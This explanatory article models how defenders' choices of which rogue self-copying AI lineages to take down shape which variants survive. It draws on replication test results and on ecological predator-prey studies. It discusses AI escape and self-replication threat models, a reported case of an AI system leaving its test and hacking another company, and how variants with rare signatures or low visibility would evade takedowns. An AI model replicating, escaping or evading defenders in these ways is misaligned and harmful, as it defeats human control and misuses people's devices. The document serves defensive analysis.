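# Targeting the largest or most visible rogue AI lineages: how takedowns shape which variants survive

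## Takedowns as natural selection on self-copying AI

A rogue self-copying AI is a program, built around an AI model, that installs working copies of itself on other people's computers without their permission and outside its maker's control. Researchers call the underlying ability autonomous replication and adaptation. If such a program reached many thousands of machines, the people defending against it (security firms, network operators, device makers, police) would not have enough staff, time or legal power to remove every copy at once. They would have to choose which copies to remove, and that choice could affect which variants survive.

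Suppose some versions of the program copy themselves at every opportunity and others seldom do. If defenders mostly find and remove the versions that copy often, those that seldom copy will make up a larger share of what remains. If defenders mostly remove the versions they know how to recognise, they leave behind the ones they cannot recognise. Nobody has to intend either result. Biologists call this natural selection, and their account applies to software wherever its conditions hold.

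A *lineage* is all the running copies that descend from one ancestor and inherit its traits. A *variant* is a version that differs from others in some inherited trait, so one lineage can contain several variants. *Replication propensity* is how strongly a variant tends to make further copies of itself, and a *fast copier* is a variant with a high replication propensity. A *takedown* is any action by defenders that removes running copies or the machines and accounts those copies depend on. A *targeting rule* is how defenders divide their takedowns among lineages, for example by going after the largest lineage or the most visible one.

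### Self-copying AI in late 2026

The most direct evidence on how such a population might start comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They concluded that models of this class may be months away from copying themselves across household gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that it reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four out of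 five trials. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past improvement to estimate that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

A replicator of this sort would have no central point that anyone could shut off. The largest commercial models, some of which may exceed 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where, as Nolan explains, their developers can watch and stop them. But no company controls where a small downloadable model runs. Defenders would have to take down the replicator's copies piece by piece, which is why it matters which ones they target first.

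Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. For example, a population that doubled every three days, unchecked, would grow from one copy to about a thousand in a month and about a million in two. That growth is dangerous, but slow enough for defenders to carry out many rounds of takedowns. Each round can shift the mix of survivors a little, and the shifts add up.

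In the hardware tests, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that it ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. Because each copy run this way occupies 15 machines, defenders who ranked lineages by the number of infected devices would overrate those with spread-out copies relative to those whose copies each fit on a single box.

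Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that their instructions told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In his view, the experiment was built to succeed and still did not demonstrate its headline. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this. As Saxton notes, they treat the network results as an upper bound, and they write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection seriously weakens the forecast of months, but it matters much less to the point about the missing off switch, which depends on where small models can run and hardly at all on how well they break in.

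Other tests suggest rapid improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers the components of replication, and none could complete them all. The models did well at obtaining computing power but poorly at setting up copies and keeping them running. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes later experiments in which success at the full sequence rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's. These results come from test environments where no defender was trying to remove anything.

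The word "rogue" has come to cover very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in (an AI system enters computers it has no right to use), breaking out (it gets past the limits of its own environment), full escape (its copies keep running beyond their developer's reach), and infiltrating an organisation from inside. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened outside the laboratory. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) describes a July case in which an OpenAI system left its test and hacked another company. Full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October, "but perhaps nearby". By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue copies.

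Nobody has observed how takedowns affect a rogue AI lineage. The evidence on what happens when common or conspicuous variants are removed comes from predators and their prey, from antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostic tests, from botnets (networks of hijacked computers controlled by criminals), and from small experiments with AI programs. Any conclusion about rogue AI drawn from these cases is an inference, sometimes a large one.

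### When copying becomes selection

Natural selection needs three conditions, and a population of AI copies could meet or fail each of them separately.

Selection requires the copies to differ. Digital copying is nearly perfect, and it is disputed whether exact copies can evolve at all. But a population could be varied from the start if several people released different models, or the same model with different instructions. Defenders would then face several lineages, and selection could act among them even without copying errors.

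Selection requires inheritance, meaning that a copy must resemble its parent more than it resembles a random member of the population. Software meets this condition easily, since a copy normally has the same model and instructions as its source. A copy may also inherit what earlier copies learned, which genes mostly cannot pass on. Nolan reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes passing on useful things they had learned to later copies of themselves, and success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This result alone is not evidence of selection, because the notes could have improved without any variant displacing another.

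And there must be unequal reproduction: the inherited difference must affect how many descendants a copy leaves. Takedowns come in here. The number of copies in a lineage next month depends on how many it makes and on how many it loses, so a variant that copies quickly and loses copies more quickly still is a failing variant. If defenders remove copies without regard to any inherited trait, they make the population smaller and leave its make-up roughly as it was. Suppose police seize a warehouse of infected machines, and the copies on those machines are a fair sample of the whole. The seizure may be a great success as a takedown, and it exerts no selection. (In a very small population chance alone can change the mix, as it can when a coin comes up heads four times running.)

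Biologists measure the strength of selection with the *selection coefficient*, the difference in net growth rate between two variants, which is positive when the first is gaining share. If one variant doubles every three days and another every four, the coefficient is about 0.058 per day, and the ratio of the first to the second doubles every twelve days. At that pace, a fast copier that began as 1% of the population would make up half of it after about eighty days. If defenders remove a tenth of each variant every day, both grow more slowly, but the coefficient stays the same and the fast copier gains share as before. To change the coefficient, defenders have to remove a larger fraction of one variant than of the other.

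That fraction can depend on the make-up of the population. Selection is *frequency-dependent* when the coefficient changes with the variants' shares, and *negative* frequency-dependent when a variant does worse as its share rises. Birds cause this kind of selection in moths when they learn to spot the more common colour and so overlook the rarer one.

*Density dependence* is a change in growth or death rates with the total size of the population, regardless of which variants make it up. When nearly all the insecure devices on a network already hold a copy, every variant has fewer places to copy itself. This crowding often affects all variants equally, which leaves the selection coefficient unchanged. But it can favor a variant that runs on more kinds of hardware, because that variant can still spread when the usual devices are full. Zhou and Freeman found that a 9-billion-parameter model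 could get itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, so variants could realistically differ in how many types they can use.

### Numerous, conspicuous and crowded

People who talk about hitting "the biggest threat" tend to conflate how many copies a lineage has, how easily a defender notices each copy, and how many copies of all kinds exist. A copy's *visibility* is how easily a defender notices it compared with a copy of another variant, when both variants have the same number of copies.

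In a hypothetical population of 10,000 AI copies, 9,000 belong to a quiet variant and 1,000 to a noisy one. Each week, a defender has a 1% chance of noticing each quiet copy and a 10% chance of noticing each noisy one, so in an average week the defender notices 90 quiet copies and 100 noisy ones. A defender who judged size by the number of detections would conclude that the noisy variant was slightly larger, when it is a ninth the size of the quiet one. The expected number of detections is the number of copies multiplied by the chance of noticing each one, so defenders who use detections to target the largest variant may target the most visible one instead.

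The mistake matters because the two rules affect the variants differently. A defender who targets the most numerous variant puts pressure on the quiet one while it leads, then switches targets once it no longer does. This selection is frequency-dependent, because the penalty falls on whichever variant is most common. A defender who removes whatever sets off an alarm takes a tenth of the noisy copies and a hundredth of the quiet ones each week. Those rates stay the same however rare the noisy variant becomes or however common the quiet one becomes, because the penalty depends on how noisy a variant is.

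If the same population grows to 100,000 with its nine-to-one mix unchanged, spare devices run short, owners notice that their televisions are slow, and governments put more money into takedowns. Both variants then grow more slowly and lose more copies. A researcher who saw the noisy variant's growth rate fall could easily attribute the drop to the targeting rule when crowding caused it.

In practice, copying speed, numbers and visibility would often rise together. A fast copier tends to become numerous and fill up the available machines. It may also be conspicuous, since defenders could notice each attempt to reach a new machine. If speed and visibility are closely linked, takedowns that target conspicuous lineages also target fast copiers. But defenders recognise a lineage by its *signature*, meaning the features they have learned to look for, such as a telltale file or a habitual turn of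 phrase, and these may have nothing to do with speed. Removing every copy that has the telltale file favours copies without it, which may copy just as fast as the ones removed. Much of the disagreement over targeting is about how closely speed, numbers and signature are linked, and there are four main views.

One view is that fast copiers become common and visible, so takedowns aimed at the most common and visible lineages can offset the advantage of copying fast. Another is that removing the majority makes room for a minority that resists removal, and a warning by the researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry lends support to this view. A third is that defenders should target every lineage early, while each is small, because ranking lineages by size gives the smallest ones time to grow. The last is that selection among rogue AIs will matter little, since digital copies may be too alike for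 takedowns to favor some over others.

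## A model of takedowns that follow size and visibility

Whether takedowns can cancel the advantage of copying fast depends partly on arithmetic, which can be done with a model of two lineages. One lineage, the fast copier, copies itself faster than the other. Together they have N copies, of which the fast copier holds a share p. Defenders remove R copies a day, however large the population is. Without takedowns, the fast copier would outgrow the other lineage by d per day. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

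The model keeps N roughly constant, as if the copies had already filled most of the machines they could reach and crowding slowed both lineages equally. It also assumes that defenders always find R copies to remove, which fails in a very small population, where defenders might remove everything.

### How takedowns enter the selection coefficient

Let the fast copier have n₁ copies and the slower lineage n₂. They grow at rates g₁ and g₂, which count new copies minus any losses that defenders did not cause, such as an owner resetting a TV box. Each day defenders remove a fraction m₁ of the fast copier's copies and m₂ of the slower lineage's. The selection coefficient s is the difference between the two net growth rates:

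s = (g₁ − m₁) − (g₂ − m₂) = d − (m₁ − m₂)

The step from growth rates to shares is standard, and *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses it for pairs of competing cell lines. The ratio of the shares, p/(1 − p), equals n₁/n₂, and its natural logarithm changes by s per day. So the fast copier gains share whenever d is larger than the *removal gap*, m₁ − m₂.

The model uses the difference between growth rates, s, because their ratio can change even when selection does not. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises the habit among laboratory biologists of using the ratio. If defenders removed 8% a day of two lineages growing at 0.15 and 0.10, s would stay at 0.05, but the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 3.5, as though selection had become much stronger.

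### Greenwood and Elton's rule

The removal gap depends on how defenders divide their R takedowns. Biologists have the same problem with predators that choose between two kinds of prey, and many of them use a formula that Greenwood and Elton set out in 1979. Harvey and White (1990), in *Prey selection by larvae of Pyrrhosoma nymphula*, a study of damselfly larvae, give it as:

e₁/e₂ = (V · A₁/A₂)ᵇ

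A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of each prey type available, and e₁ and e₂ are the numbers the predator eats. For takedowns, A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of copies of each type running, and e₁ and e₂ are the numbers removed.

The exponent b measures how the predator responds to each type's abundance. At b = 1, the predator takes each type in proportion to its abundance, adjusted for V. Above 1, it takes more than a proportionate share of the common type, which biologists call apostatic selection, and below 1, more than a proportionate share of the rare one. If two equally visible lineages have 9,000 and 1,000 copies, defenders at b = 1 remove nine copies of the larger lineage for each copy of the smaller, so every copy runs the same risk. At b = 2, they remove 81 for each one, so a copy in the larger lineage runs nine times the risk of a copy in the smaller.

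V measures how strongly defenders prefer to target the more visible lineage, regardless of its numbers. V is inside the brackets, so the exponent b applies to it too. If the lineages are equally numerous and V is 3, defenders remove three copies of the visible lineage for each copy of the other when b is 1, and nine when b is 2.

The formula describes a pattern of choices but has no theory of predator behaviour to explain it. Manly, who had proposed a rival formula, raised this objection, according to Tucker's *Predation on Polymorphic Prey* (1988). Tucker reports that both formulas fitted the available data well, and that Greenwood and Elton's fitted better, particularly when one prey type was very rare. That is reassuring here, because the model mainly has to get the fate of rare lineages right. Manly's objection still has some force for AI, since no theory predicts the value of b for a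 group of security firms and police forces. Not all predators have a b above 1, either (Harvey and White's larvae showed no clear departure from 1).

The value of b can also change during an outbreak. *Prey switching with a linear preference trade-off* (2013) explains that some models of predators that switch between prey make the switching weaker at low densities, because a predator that meets little prey can hardly tell which type is more abundant. Defenders with a dozen detections would have much the same problem, so their b might be close to 1 in the early weeks and rise as they learned which lineage was larger.

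To put the rule into the model, note that the takedowns on the two lineages must add up to R. The fast copier's part of them is (Vp)ᵇ / [(Vp)ᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ]. Dividing each lineage's takedowns by its number of copies gives m₁ and m₂, and subtracting gives the removal gap:

m₁ − m₂ = (R/N) × [Vᵇpᵇ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹] / [Vᵇpᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ]

R/N is the share of the population that defenders remove each day, and everything else scales with it. When b and V are both 1, the fraction on the right is zero, so takedowns exert no selection, however many there are.

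### Extra attention to the common lineage

Suppose defenders hit the common lineage disproportionately, with b = 2, and the two lineages are equally visible, so V = 1. There are 10,000 copies and 1,000 takedowns a day, which makes R/N 0.10. The fast copier's advantage d is 0.05 a day. The removal gap simplifies to:

m₁ − m₂ = 0.10 × (2p − 1) / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The mix stops changing when this equals 0.05. Rearranging gives 2p² − 6p + 3 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √3)/2, or about 63%.

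| Fast copier's share | Takedowns a day that hit it | Its daily losses | The slower lineage's daily losses | Selection coefficient per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10.1% | +0.150 |
| 20% | 59 | 2.9% | 11.8% | +0.138 |
| 50% | 500 | 10.0% | 10.0% | +0.050 |
| 63% | 750 | 11.8% | 6.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 941 | 11.8% | 2.9% | −0.038 |
| 99% | about 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.1% | −0.050 |

The fast copier gains share when it is below 63% of the population and loses share when it is above, so the population returns to the same mix after a disturbance. The fast copier remains the majority without taking over, and the slower lineage survives only because defenders give it relatively little attention.

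The top rows of the table show that targeting the larger lineage restrains a fast copier only after it has become common. While the fast copier is rare, nearly all the takedowns fall on its rival, which adds to the fast copier's advantage. It grows from 1% to half the population in about 36 days, compared with about 92 days if defenders had removed copies blindly.

The value of b decides where the mix settles. At b = 1.5 the fast copier settles near 77%. At b = 1.1 it settles at about 99.9%, which leaves the slower lineage with ten copies out of 10,000. That equilibrium probably wouldn't last in practice, because a run of bad luck would wipe out ten copies. In a related ecological model, Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, found that once births and deaths happen at random, a coexistence that looks stable in the equations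 collapses in a cascade of extinctions. A mix of 63% and 37% in a population of 10,000 is much safer, because both lineages have thousands of copies and the takedowns favour whichever one falls behind.

### When the population outgrows the takedowns

As a fast copier approaches 100% of the population, it absorbs nearly every takedown and loses a fraction R/N of its copies each day. The few remaining copies of the slower lineage lose almost nothing. The removal gap therefore approaches R/N, and this holds for any b above 1 and any level of visibility. So takedowns can reverse the growth of a fast copier that has almost taken over only if

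d < R/N, or equivalently N < R/d

With 1,000 takedowns a day and an advantage of 0.05, the limit is 20,000 copies.

If the population in the example doubles while R stays fixed, it reaches that limit exactly. No mix is stable, and the fast copier takes over very slowly. Its share takes about 400 days to rise from 63% to 90%, and the last few per cent would take far longer. If the population triples instead, the share reaches 90% in about 77 days and 99% in about 220. A population that doubled every three days would therefore lose its stable mix in three days, even if the defenders' rule and the lineages stayed the same.

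Stick insects may show the same weakening. According to *Exploring context dependency in eco‐evolutionary patterns with the stick insect Timema cristinae*, an earlier field experiment found that selection against poorly camouflaged insects was weaker where stick insects were plentiful, probably because the predators were already full.

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, do not run into this limit, because they multiply on their prey. *Sustainable Diversity of Phage-Bacteria Systems* (Mitarai, Marantos and Sneppen, 2023) describes a process that microbiologists call "kill the winner", in which a bacterial strain's growth rate affects only the size of its phage population. In the simplest version, a strain that divides twice as fast supports twice as many phages but becomes no more numerous, which leaves nutrients for slower strains. Defenders with a fixed staff are a poor match for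 phages, but they would resemble phages more closely if each takedown made further takedowns of the same lineage easier, for instance because a captured copy gave every other security firm a signature to search for.

Assuming a constant population also means assuming that the slower lineage can lose copies to something other than takedowns. When a fast copier makes up nearly all of a constant population, it must grow at R/N to replace its losses, so the slower lineage must grow at R/N − d. In the tripled population that is about −0.017 a day. The slower lineage is therefore shrinking even though defenders no longer target it, perhaps because owners reset their devices or rival copies push it off machines. Without such losses, it could always persist in small numbers. Crowding can also reduce d itself. Chevin shows that when two types have the same maximum population size, the selection coefficient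 falls to zero as the population approaches it. The limit of R/d is therefore on the pessimistic side for a crowded network and fits better where machines change hands often.

### Sending every takedown to the largest lineage

Defenders might rank the lineages and direct every takedown at the top-ranked one. Greenwood and Elton's rule gives this result as b becomes very large.

With 10,000 equally visible copies, a fast copier with just under half the population loses nothing to takedowns, and its selection coefficient is about 0.25 a day. With just over half, it has about 5,000 copies and takes all 1,000 daily takedowns, so it loses a fifth of its copies each day and its selection coefficient drops to −0.15. This change is abrupt enough that the system has to be treated as mathematically discontinuous, as *Prey switching with a linear preference trade-off* notes for models of predators that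 always choose the best available diet. The fast copier's share gets stuck at 50%. To keep it there, defenders would have to switch back and forth between the lineages, with about five-eighths of the takedowns going to the fast copier.

This rule also works in a larger population. When the fast copier holds half the copies, the removal gap is twice R/N, so defenders can hold it at that share until the population reaches 2R/d, or 40,000 copies. Between 20,000 and 40,000 copies, the outcome depends on when defenders start. In a population of 30,000, they can push a fast copier back to half if it holds less than two-thirds of the copies, but it keeps gaining if it holds more.

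All of this requires an up-to-date and accurate ranking. Suppose defenders in the population of 10,000 started targeting the fast copier at the 50% mark and did not check the ranking again for a month. If they could find every copy, they would remove the last one after about eight days, and only the slower lineage would remain. If defenders ranked lineages by detections, differences in visibility would also change the share at which they switch targets. They would target a fast copier three times as visible as its rival once it reached 25% of the population, but would not target one a third as visible until it reached 75%.

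### Visibility without extra attention to numbers

Now suppose defenders pay no extra attention to the common lineage, so b = 1, but the fast copier is three times as visible, so V = 3. Let d be 0.10 and R/N also 0.10. The removal gap becomes:

m₁ − m₂ = (R/N)(V − 1) / [1 + (V − 1)p] = 0.20 / (1 + 2p)

This equals 0.10 when p is one half. The gap shrinks as p rises, so the fast copier loses share below 50% and gains share above it. A population on either side of 50% therefore moves further away from it and ends up with a single lineage.

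This happens because a fixed number of takedowns is spread over more loud copies as the fast, loud lineage grows. When the loud lineage has 1,000 of the 10,000 copies, it takes 250 of the day's 1,000 takedowns and loses a quarter of its copies, while the slower lineage loses about 8%. When it has 9,000 copies, it takes 964 takedowns but loses only 10.7% of its copies, against 3.6% for the slower lineage. The gap in removal rates has fallen from about 17 percentage points to 7, which is no longer enough to offset an advantage of 0.10. If defenders could act on every detection, a loud copy would face the same risk however many others there were.

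By the formula, the starting mix matters only when d is between (R/N)(V − 1)/V and (R/N)(V − 1), which are about 0.067 and 0.20 with these numbers. Below that range the fast copier loses share at every mix, and above it the fast copier gains share at every mix. Within the range, the same fast copier disappears if defenders attack it early and takes over if they attack it late. The two lineages do not coexist anywhere in the range, so visibility alone does not protect diversity.

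Visibility does matter when defenders also give extra attention to larger lineages. With b = 2, d = 0.05 and R/N = 0.10, a fast copier as visible as its rival settled at 63% of the population. It would settle near 15% if it were three times as visible, and near 95% if it were a third as visible. A less visible fast copier can therefore make up nearly the whole population even under a rule meant to restrain common lineages.

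### A variant with a new signature

So far, each lineage has had one copying speed and one signature, and defenders could easily tell the two lineages apart. Real defenders would count copies by signature.

When b is again 2 and V is again 1, with R/N = 0.10, and a variant with an unfamiliar signature makes up 1% of the population, defenders remove its copies at about 0.001 a day and the majority's at about 0.101 a day. Neither rate depends on the variant's copying speed. Its signature alone gives it an advantage of 0.10 a day, twice what the fast copier gained from speed in the earlier example.

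If the newcomer copies exactly as fast as the majority, its ratio to the majority doubles about every seven days. With a growth advantage of 0.05, the ratio doubles in under five days, and even with a growth disadvantage of 0.05, it doubles every two weeks. Targeting by number penalises a common signature, so it restrains fast copying only while the fast copiers all carry the signature that defenders are targeting, and a fast copier with a rare signature gains share quickly.

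Tucker notes that the rule extends easily to more than two types. Imagine 4,000 slow copies that share one signature, and 6,000 fast copies split evenly among six signatures. The slow lineage is the largest, so with b = 2 and equal visibility, it receives 727 of the 1,000 takedowns and loses 18% of its copies a day, while each fast lineage loses under 5%. Defenders who went after the largest lineage would help the fast copiers. If the slow and fast lineages differed in growth by 0.05 a day, as before, the fast ones would settle at a combined share of about 92%, compared with 63% when they all had the same signature.

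Mitarai and colleagues describe the opposite outcome in simulations where one phage can infect several species of bacteria. A slower-growing species can displace a faster one if the phage attacks it less readily, and even species with very high growth rates die out. A takedown method that worked against several AI lineages at once might have the same effect. Which lineage it favoured would depend on how well it worked on each, and the survivor could as easily be fast-growing as slow-growing.

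### When takedowns penalise copying itself

Takedowns act on replication propensity itself if copying fast is what makes a lineage visible, but the penalty has to be surprisingly steep.

Suppose visibility is proportional to copying speed, so that a lineage that copies 1.5 times as fast is 1.5 times as visible, and b = 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be the numbers of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and c the average over the whole population. If the two lineages differ only in copying speed, d is c₁ − c₂. The removal gap is (R/N)(c₁ − c₂)/c, and so:

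s = (c₁ − c₂) × [1 − (R/N)/c]

The bracket is negative only if R/N is larger than c, meaning that defenders remove copies faster than the population makes them. In a steady or growing population, visibility proportional to copying speed can at most cancel the fast copier's advantage. Each copying attempt carries the same risk of discovery for both lineages, so if an attempt is worth making for the slow one, the fast one benefits from making more.

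Takedowns reverse the faster copier's advantage only if visibility rises more steeply than speed. Suppose the fast copier makes 0.15 new copies a day and the slow one 0.10, with R/N at 0.10. Under the limits worked out for visibility alone, the fast copier loses share whatever the mix of the two only if it is more than twice as visible, though it copies 1.5 times as fast. An alarm that reacted to bursts of connections but ignored occasional ones could produce a difference that large, while a search for a telltale file would leave both copiers equally visible.

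Takedowns also penalise propensity if a fast copier cannot change its signature (the features that defenders look for) without slowing down. "Kill the winner" depends on a similar trade-off, in which the strongest competitors are the least resistant to attack. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* found a significant trade-off in communities of marine bacteria when viruses and single-celled predators (protists) attacked them together. When the protists acted alone, the trade-off was weak and less consistent, so even among bacteria it depends on which predators or viruses attack.

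In software, how closely a signature is linked to copying speed probably depends on which signature defenders choose. A variant could lose a file name or a habitual phrase and still copy just as fast, but a signature taken from the copying routine itself might be harder to shed. Suppose the link breaks in a population of 10,000 made up almost entirely of fast copiers, and one of them acquires a new signature without slowing down. With b = 2 and R/N = 0.10, its descendants would make up a quarter of the population in about 82 days, if chance does not remove it in the first few days.

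## The view that targeting the common and the loud restrains fast copiers

Defenders may be able to hold back the fastest copier without knowing which variant it is. A variant that copies fast tends to become numerous and conspicuous, so security firms collect more samples of it and spend more time on it, and network operators and police hear about it sooner. As it spreads, defenders remove a growing fraction of its copies, until the losses cancel the advantage of copying fast. If it then declines, defenders turn to whichever variant has replaced it.

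On this view, defenders can restrain a fast copier even if they are wrong about why it is growing and haven't agreed on a plan. Each firm only has to give priority to whatever fills most of its own queue, because the firms will then remove more than a proportionate share of the common lineage. In the model, that kind of extra attention (with b at 2) stopped a fast copier's growth at 63% of the population.

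Ecologists developed and defended this mechanism with birds, fish and snails in mind. Applying it to rogue AI is an inference, and it is only as strong as the similarity between how security analysts choose targets and how birds choose prey.

### How predators come to concentrate on common prey

The idea goes back to the Dutch ecologist Luuk Tinbergen, whose group spent eight years recording which insects great tits and other forest birds brought to their nestlings. *Foraging decisions in Starlings* (J. M. Tinbergen, 1981) summarises the pattern the group published in 1960. When an insect species first appeared in spring, at low density, the birds took fewer than expected for its density. They took a great many at intermediate densities, and again fewer than expected at the highest densities.

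Luuk Tinbergen explained the sudden rise with a "searching image", which biologists now usually call a search image. Kamil and Bond (2001) describe his hypothesis in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*. When a bird happens to find the same kind of insect several times in quick succession, those finds activate a representation of the insect in the bird's nervous system. The bird then searches for particular features of that representation, and so finds more insects of that kind. A rare insect never triggers this, because the bird doesn't find it often enough.

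Bryan Clarke, a British geneticist, worked out how this would affect the prey. Tucker recounts that Clarke proposed the term apostatic selection in 1962. The "apostates" are the rare forms, which gain because they look different. Clarke's evidence included a new analysis of experiments from the early 1940s, in which rudd, a freshwater fish, ate water bugs in several shades of brown. The rudd ate more bugs of a distinctive shade than expected when that shade was common, and fewer when it was rare.

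An analyst at a security firm could go through much the same steps. As samples of the common lineage keep arriving, the analyst notices what they share, perhaps a file name or a way of contacting other copies, and writes a rule that security software uses to recognise the lineage. The software then finds copies that nobody would have spotted before. A lineage that turns up once a month may never get a rule, because it is hard to tell from a single sample which features are typical. Each copy of the common lineage is then more likely to be found than each copy of the rare one.

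The view does not depend on search images, because predators also have other reasons to concentrate on common prey. According to Tucker, they return to places where they hunted well, they get better at handling food they eat often, and they may not bother to try unfamiliar items. Defenders have similar reasons to concentrate on common lineages. A hosting company that has closed fifty accounts belonging to one lineage will probably close the fifty-first quickly, and lawyers can reuse a court order they have already drafted.

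Luuk Tinbergen's field data could not show that birds form search images. In 1970 the ecologist Royama explained the same pattern without any change in the birds' perception. Each insect species lives in a particular kind of place, and Royama argued that birds move to the places where hunting is currently most productive. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers had to control what the predator saw.

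### Blue jays and digital moths

Kamil and Pietrewicz trained captive blue jays to peck at photographs of moths resting on tree bark. Kamil and Bond write that the jays got better at finding one species when they saw eight of that species in a row, but did not improve when two species appeared in random order.

According to Tucker, Guilford and Dawkins pointed out in 1987 that predators in such experiments might just have learned to search more slowly. A slower search should help a bird find any hidden prey, whereas a search image for one type should make other types harder to find. A later experiment that Kamil and Bond describe supports search images. Jays that had just seen a run of one type of digital moth on a computer screen became worse at finding a different type if it was better hidden, but the run made no difference if it was easier to see.

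The two researchers then let six jays hunt a starting population of 240 digital moths, 80 of each of three types. The moths that the jays found died, and the ones they missed bred to restore the population for the next day. The three types settled at steady numbers whatever the starting mix, and returned to those numbers after the researchers changed them. One type, somewhat better hidden than the others, settled at a higher number without taking over.

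A new type, about as well hidden as the rest, increased until the jays learned to find it, then fell back to a steady level. Another was so well hidden that only two of the six jays had learned to find it even after fifty generations. It came to dominate the population, and the other types would have died out if the researchers had not kept at least five of each alive. The model showed a similar risk from fast copiers that are hard to see.

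In their next experiment, reported in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (2002), Bond and Kamil let the moths evolve. Each moth had a digital chromosome that determined its wing pattern and could mutate. Four jays hunted a population of 200 moths for 100 generations, at one generation a day. The researchers ran the experiment three times from the same starting population. A moth that the jays overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found. For comparison, the researchers simulated populations without selection, and others in which better-hidden moths bred more no matter how common their pattern was.

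The moths hunted by jays became much more varied. Bond and Kamil's index of variety rose from 0.27 to 0.53, and all three populations ended up more varied than those under the simulated selection for camouflage. The moths also became harder to find, with the camouflage index rising from 0.47 to 0.60. But camouflage improved less than under the simulated selection, probably because moths with mediocre camouflage could survive if they looked unusual.

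If analysts act like jays, defenders who target common signatures should expect to face more signatures over time. The copies should also become harder to find, as other targets do in medicine and farming, but more slowly than if defenders had removed whatever was easiest to see.

Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman (2016), in *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation*, found that predators perform worse against prey populations of several colours, and that the mixture may protect the whole population. A targeting rule that keeps slower lineages alive alongside a fast one could therefore also leave defenders with a population that is harder to clear.

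The digital moths all bred at the same rate, and some left more descendants than others only because the jays had more trouble finding them. The experiments show that attention to common types can preserve variety and contain a modest advantage in camouflage. They did not test whether it could also contain an advantage in copying speed, so for that claim the view relies on the model's arithmetic.

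### Clay salamanders and wild birds

Captive jays pecking at a screen might behave differently from wild birds with other things to eat. Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009), in *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, tested wild birds at the edge of a wood in Tennessee. They made clay salamanders, some plain and some with a stripe down the back, and glued half a peanut under each. For six days they hid 45 plain and 5 striped salamanders in trays of leaf litter and counted how many still had their peanuts each evening. On the seventh day they put out 25 of each. Birds attacked 16 of the plain ones and 6 of the striped ones.

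The researchers then reversed the proportions for six days and ran another test with equal numbers of each form. This time the birds attacked 19 striped salamanders and 11 plain ones. Blue jays were the only birds the researchers saw taking peanuts. The researchers did not test whether the jays were using search images, but the birds concentrated on whichever form had been common.

Defenders can target the common lineage noticeably more than rare ones and still restrain it very little. Over the twelve days with unequal numbers, the common form lost about 44% of its salamanders a day and the rare form about 28%. A common salamander therefore ran about 1.6 times the risk of a rare one, compared with nine times in the model with b at 2. Fitting Greenwood and Elton's rule to the salamander results gives a b of only about 1.2, or nearer 1.3 after allowing for the prey the birds had already removed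 earlier in the day. With the same takedowns and growth advantage as in the earlier example, a fast copier would then settle at about 90% to 97% of the population. These figures are rough, since the birds had only five rare salamanders a day to find, and analysts may well focus more narrowly than jays.

### Snails and damselflies

Researchers have found it much harder to demonstrate apostatic selection in wild prey. Clarke looked for it in two species of *Cepaea*, the banded land snails common in European hedges and grassland. Both come in several colours and patterns, and song thrushes eat both. If thrushes concentrate on the most common appearance, a pattern common in one species should be rare in the other at sites where both live. Clarke found this relationship.

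In the dispute that followed, as Tucker describes it, Carter objected that Clarke had included colonies where visual selection did not affect the colours. Carter also argued that the two species should differ more when they live together than when they live in separate neighbouring colonies, and found the reverse. Clarke replied that neighbouring colonies can have different backgrounds, which would hide the effect. Later researchers looked at other mixed colonies and did not find the divergence. Tucker concluded in 1988 that there was no direct evidence of apostatic selection in *Cepaea*. *Color polymorphism in a land snail Cepaea nemoralis* (Surmacki, Ożarowska-Nowicka and Rosin, 2013) still described evidence on both sides.

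Surmacki and colleagues also used a model of bird vision to estimate how visible the shells are to thrushes. Plain pink shells were better hidden than banded ones against green plants, but the types did not differ significantly on bare soil and dry plants. A thrush that takes many banded snails in a green meadow might be doing so because they are common or because they are easy to see. It would be similarly unclear from takedown records whether one AI lineage was losing more copies because it was common or because it was easy to detect.

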